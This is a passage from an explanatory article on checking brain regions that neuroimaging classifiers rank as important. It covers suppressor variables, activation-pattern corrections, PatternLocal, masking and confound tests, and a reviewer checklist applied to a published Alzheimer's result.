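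A result near chance may only mean the study was too small. An effect as small as the putamen's in Parkinson's disease corresponds to an accuracy of about 53%, and distinguishing that from guessing would take roughly 2,000 test scans.

Researchers can also leave traces of a region they meant to remove. If they black out each person's hippocampus along its own outline, the hole still shows how big the hippocampus was, so they should use the same mask for everyone. In a connectivity model that describes each region by its correlations with all the others, they have to delete the region's column as well as its row.

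The medial temporal lobe was not among the leading groups for Alzheimer's disease in Zhang and Tang's RegionFM. The model would be a good candidate for these experiments because it already processes each group of regions separately. Researchers could train it on the medial temporal images alone, then retrain it without the lateral temporal and ventricle images.

### Why an unsupported region may rank high

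An unsupported region may be an artefact of the explanation method. Clark and colleagues found that attribution maps highlight a watermark whether or not the network learned to use it. The watermark received much less importance when they encoded bright areas with small numbers instead of large ones. This suggests that researchers can check a brain region by inverting the brightness of every scan, retraining the model and drawing the map again. The inverted scans contain the same information, so a region that loses most of its importance was probably highlighted because of its brightness.

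If the model does use the region, it may have learned noise in a small training set, a shortcut such as a scanner difference, or a real effect of the disease that nobody has reported. The region may also be a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the diagnosis but helps the model cancel noise in another region.

### A worked example of a suppressor

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why classifiers give weight to suppressors. In their simplest example, one measurement channel contains a signal plus noise and the other contains only the same noise.

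In a version with brain volumes, suppose that hippocampal volume depends on both disease and head size, while the volume of the pons, part of the brainstem, depends only on head size. The made-up numbers below are differences from the healthy average.

| Person | Hippocampus | Pons | Hippocampus minus pons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, small head | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Patient, large head | +1 | +2 | −1 |
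| Healthy, small head | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Healthy, large head | +2 | +2 | 0 |

No cut-off for hippocampal volume classifies all four people correctly, because the patient with a large head has a bigger hippocampus than the healthy person with a small head. Subtracting the volume of the pons removes the effect of head size, and a cut-off of −0.5 then classifies all four correctly. The weights are +1 for the hippocampus and −1 for the pons, so ranking regions by the size of their weights would put the two level, even though the average volume of the pons is the same in patients and healthy people.

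A suppressor can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, channel 1 averages +1.5 in one group and −1.5 in the other, and channel 2 averages 0 in both. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in channel 1 and 0.15 in channel 2, with a covariance of −0.30. The best weights are the inverse of the noise covariance matrix Σ multiplied by the difference between the group averages:

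w ∝ Σ⁻¹ (3, 0) ∝ (1, 2).

Channel 2 has no signal, but it gets twice the weight of channel 1 because it cancels much of channel 1's noise. The noise variance of x₁ + 2x₂ is 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42, compared with 1.02 for channel 1 alone. Adding channel 2 raises accuracy from about 93% to 99% when the groups are equal in size. If researchers scaled both channels to the same noise level, channel 2 would still get about 0.77 times the weight of channel 1.

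Masking does not show that a region is a suppressor. In the example with four people, setting the pons to zero makes the classifier misclassify two people, so the pons looks important. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows mathematically that masking-type tests and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature between people, both assign importance to a suppressor.

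Training a classifier on the region alone reveals a suppressor. As *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* explains, a model that receives only the suppressor cannot predict better than chance.

It is sensible for a model to use a suppressor to correct for head size. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, warn that suppressors will often differ from what an expert expects, so an expert who judges a model by its highlighted regions could reject a sound one. They also describe the opposite mistake, in which a reader repeatedly sees the same suppressor highlighted and concludes that it contains information about the disease.

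### Correcting linear models with activation patterns

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction in 2013. Researchers calculate how each region varies with the model's output, instead of reading the model's weights. For a model with output ŝ = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, the activation pattern is

aⱼ ∝ Cov(xⱼ, ŝ).

In the example with four people, the outputs are −1, −1, 0 and 0. Their covariance with the hippocampus is 0.25 and their covariance with the pons is 0. In the example with two channels, the variance of channel 1 over both groups is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27, so the pattern is

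- channel 1: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67
- channel 2: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.

The correction can also recover missing regions. In the example of the hippocampus and its temporal neighbour, the neighbour's weight is zero, but the two regions' pattern values are in the ratio 1.5 to 1.2.

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated 64-channel datasets in which they knew which channels contained the signal. The classifiers' weights correlated with the true signal pattern at 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the constraint placed on the weights during training, while the corrected patterns correlated at 0.96 to 0.99. The classifiers consistently gave large weights to one corner of the channel grid that contained no signal, and these weights would have passed a test of statistical significance, so a region can rank high in every training run and still be a suppressor.

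Researchers already use the correction in studies of brain connectivity. For example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* calculated the covariance between each connection and the model's predicted scores, then averaged the results over 40 splits of the data.

The correction has limits even for linear models. For ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each region and the diagnosis, which comparing group averages would also give. The pattern highlights every region correlated with the signal, so it does not show which of several shrinking neighbours the model relied on. If the model separates the groups poorly, noise left in its output also affects the pattern. Haufe and colleagues suggest using accuracy to decide whether a pattern is worth interpreting, and the patterns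 from the autism and Parkinson's models that barely beat simple methods may not be.

### Why the correction is harder for deep models

A deep network can respond to combinations of regions that don't show up in the covariance between any single region and the diagnosis. Suppose a diagnosis depends on whether two regions deviate from average in the same direction. Neither region on its own covaries with the diagnosis, so an activation pattern would give both a score of zero, although the model must use both to predict the diagnosis.

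Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, note that earlier extensions of activation patterns to deep networks did poorly on tests with nonlinear suppressors. Their own method, PatternLocal, works on one scan at a time:

1. It approximates the deep model near that scan with a linear model, using an existing method such as LIME, which hides parts of the input and records how the output changes.
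2. It finds training examples similar to the scan and calculates the linear model's output for each.
3. It calculates how each region varies with that output across the similar examples.

They tested the idea on a problem with three variables:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d.

The label depends on whether the signals s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, and x₃ contains only noise. LIME and two other common methods gave x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal also did better than the alternatives on a benchmark of synthetic images.

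PatternLocal needs the training data, enough examples similar to the scan in question, and a way to divide every scan into the same parts. An atlas provides the division, but a dataset of a few hundred people may contain few close matches for any one patient. Gjølbye and colleagues stabilise the calculation by penalising large values, but this cannot make up for a lack of similar scans. Attention weights do not approximate the model's output, so researchers would have to apply PatternLocal to the model itself instead of using it to correct the attention ranking.

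Strong suppressors may be less common in practice than these examples imply. In simulations based on electrical recordings from the surface of the brain, features without any signal rarely got high weights.

### Telling the causes apart

| Cause of the unsupported region | Score with other seeds | Accuracy when the region is masked | Model trained on the region alone | That model on new patients |
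|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Changes | Varies | Near chance | Near chance |
| Artefact of the explanation method | Usually stays high | Barely changes | Not informative | Not informative |
| Suppressor | Often stays high | Falls | Near chance | Near chance |
| Shortcut | Often stays high | Falls | Beats chance | Near chance if the shortcut is absent |
| Unreported effect of the disease | Often stays high | Falls | Beats chance | Beats chance |

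A region that matters only in combination with another will look like a suppressor in this table. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by measuring the correlation between the two regions in each diagnostic group. The correlation is the same in both groups in the suppressor examples, but differs between groups when the diagnosis depends on the combination.

### A sequence for reviewers

A reviewer can ask for the following steps, roughly in order of cost:

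1. **Repeat the training with different seeds.** The researchers should report how often the region is in the top ten. With 90 regions, a random ranking would put it there one time in nine.
2. **Mask the region.** They should mask it together with its mirror image and compare the effect with masking random groups of regions of the same size.
3. **Check confounds.** They should test whether the region's score follows age, sex, head motion or site, then repeat the ranking on groups matched for these.
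4. **Test an outside cohort.** They should apply the trained model unchanged to new people, and also train a new model on those people to see whether the region ranks high again.
5. **Compare with group statistics on the same data.** They should give the region's average difference between the groups as well as its effect size, because heavy noise shrinks the effect size and can hide a real difference.
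6. **Call the region a candidate finding.** This wording is appropriate only if the region has passed the other steps.

A group difference in the training data is not independent confirmation, because the model learned from the same people and their chance differences. Testing for one there mainly helps to identify suppressors, which show no difference. A difference in the outside cohort is stronger evidence, but researchers still need the confound checks because both datasets can share a confound. If patients are older than volunteers in both, for example, a region that reflects age will differ between the groups in both.

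Shen, Song and colleagues (2026) word their claims this carefully. In *NeuroAlign*, they trained a model to detect cognitive impairment from functional and diffusion MRI, and they describe the patterns it highlights as "model-derived attributions rather than validated clinical or causal biomarkers". They also report that the model transferred only partially between datasets.

### The "posterior" result for Alzheimer's disease

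Xu and colleagues described the "posterior" area that ContrastPool highlighted in ADNI data as new to the literature, and suggested that Alzheimer's disease may affect voluntary control of spatial attention.

| Step | What they did |
|---|---|
| Other seeds | Used one random seed with ten-fold cross-validation, and did not report whether the area recurred across the ten models |
| Masking | Did not report masking any region; switched parts of the attention mechanism off, but only on the autism data |
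| Confounds | Inspected plots for site differences, but only on the autism data |
| Outside cohort | Did not test one for Alzheimer's disease |
| Group statistics | Did not report a group comparison for the area |

None of the steps was complete for this result, so the area is not yet a candidate finding. Xu and colleagues claimed only that the attention weights "may shed some light" on disease.

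The result also has ordinary explanations. The researchers merged regions from the same area before drawing the diagram of the 20 connections with the most attention. By a rough count, 11 of the atlas's 100 regions are labelled "posterior" in the dorsal attention network. Twenty connections have 40 ends, so about four would fall in that area by chance. The area also borders parietal regions that connectivity studies already link to Alzheimer's disease, and it could have received some of their attention if it is correlated with them.

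Much of the missing work would need no new data. The ten cross-validation models already exist in principle, and the researchers could compare the two groups they used to build the contrast network (891 and 167 people). A test of one connection chosen in advance could reliably detect effect sizes down to about 0.24. Testing all 4,950 connections with a strict correction would raise that minimum to about 0.44, so it could miss a small real effect.

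### What happened when researchers followed up

Follow-up has sometimes shown that an unexpected location was wrong. Haufe and colleagues used a linear method to extract five brain rhythms from a five-minute recording, made with 59 scalp electrodes while a person rested with closed eyes. The method's weights were largest over the centre of the head for all five rhythms. The activation patterns instead placed three of them in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, where they would be expected from earlier research. A single source in the brain explained each pattern almost perfectly (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98) but the weights poorly (0.27 to 0.56).

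Asare's masking experiments on tumour classifiers, which showed that the models hardly used the image borders their maps highlighted, are another example.

In a well-known example from photographs, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark when a model recognised horses, and researchers concluded that the model had learned to use the watermark. Clark and colleagues used the same settings for one version of the method in their own watermark experiment, so their results cast doubt on this conclusion. It may still be correct, but the map alone could not establish that.

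Well-documented confirmations seem to be much rarer. For Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and autism, there seems to be no clear case in which a classifier highlighted an unexpected region and independent studies later showed that the disease affects it. One reason may be that papers usually end by proposing further study of a region, and the next paper introduces a new model with a new list of regions.

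### What reporting guidance asks for

Regulators and standards bodies ask for explanations without specifying how to check them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that users be able to interpret the output of high-risk systems. In a 2024 paper, Haufe and colleagues reviewed several frameworks, including assessment guidelines from the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, and a preliminary standard from the German Institute for Standardization. They found the frameworks too abstract to give concrete rules for particular uses.

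One proposal is that developers first establish what users need to know, turn that into a formal requirement, design a method to meet it, and test the method on data with known answers. Only then would they assess robustness and agreement with human knowledge. This order would change how researchers report brain regions, because people want different things from a ranking. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs a list of every region the model uses, including suppressors, while a neuroscientist looking for effects of a disease needs a list without suppressors. A doctor may want to know whether the model relies on a confound.

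A paper that publishes one ranking should therefore state which of these questions the ranking is meant to answer. It should also report how many seeds, layers and explanation methods the researchers tried, and which checks on unsupported regions they left out.
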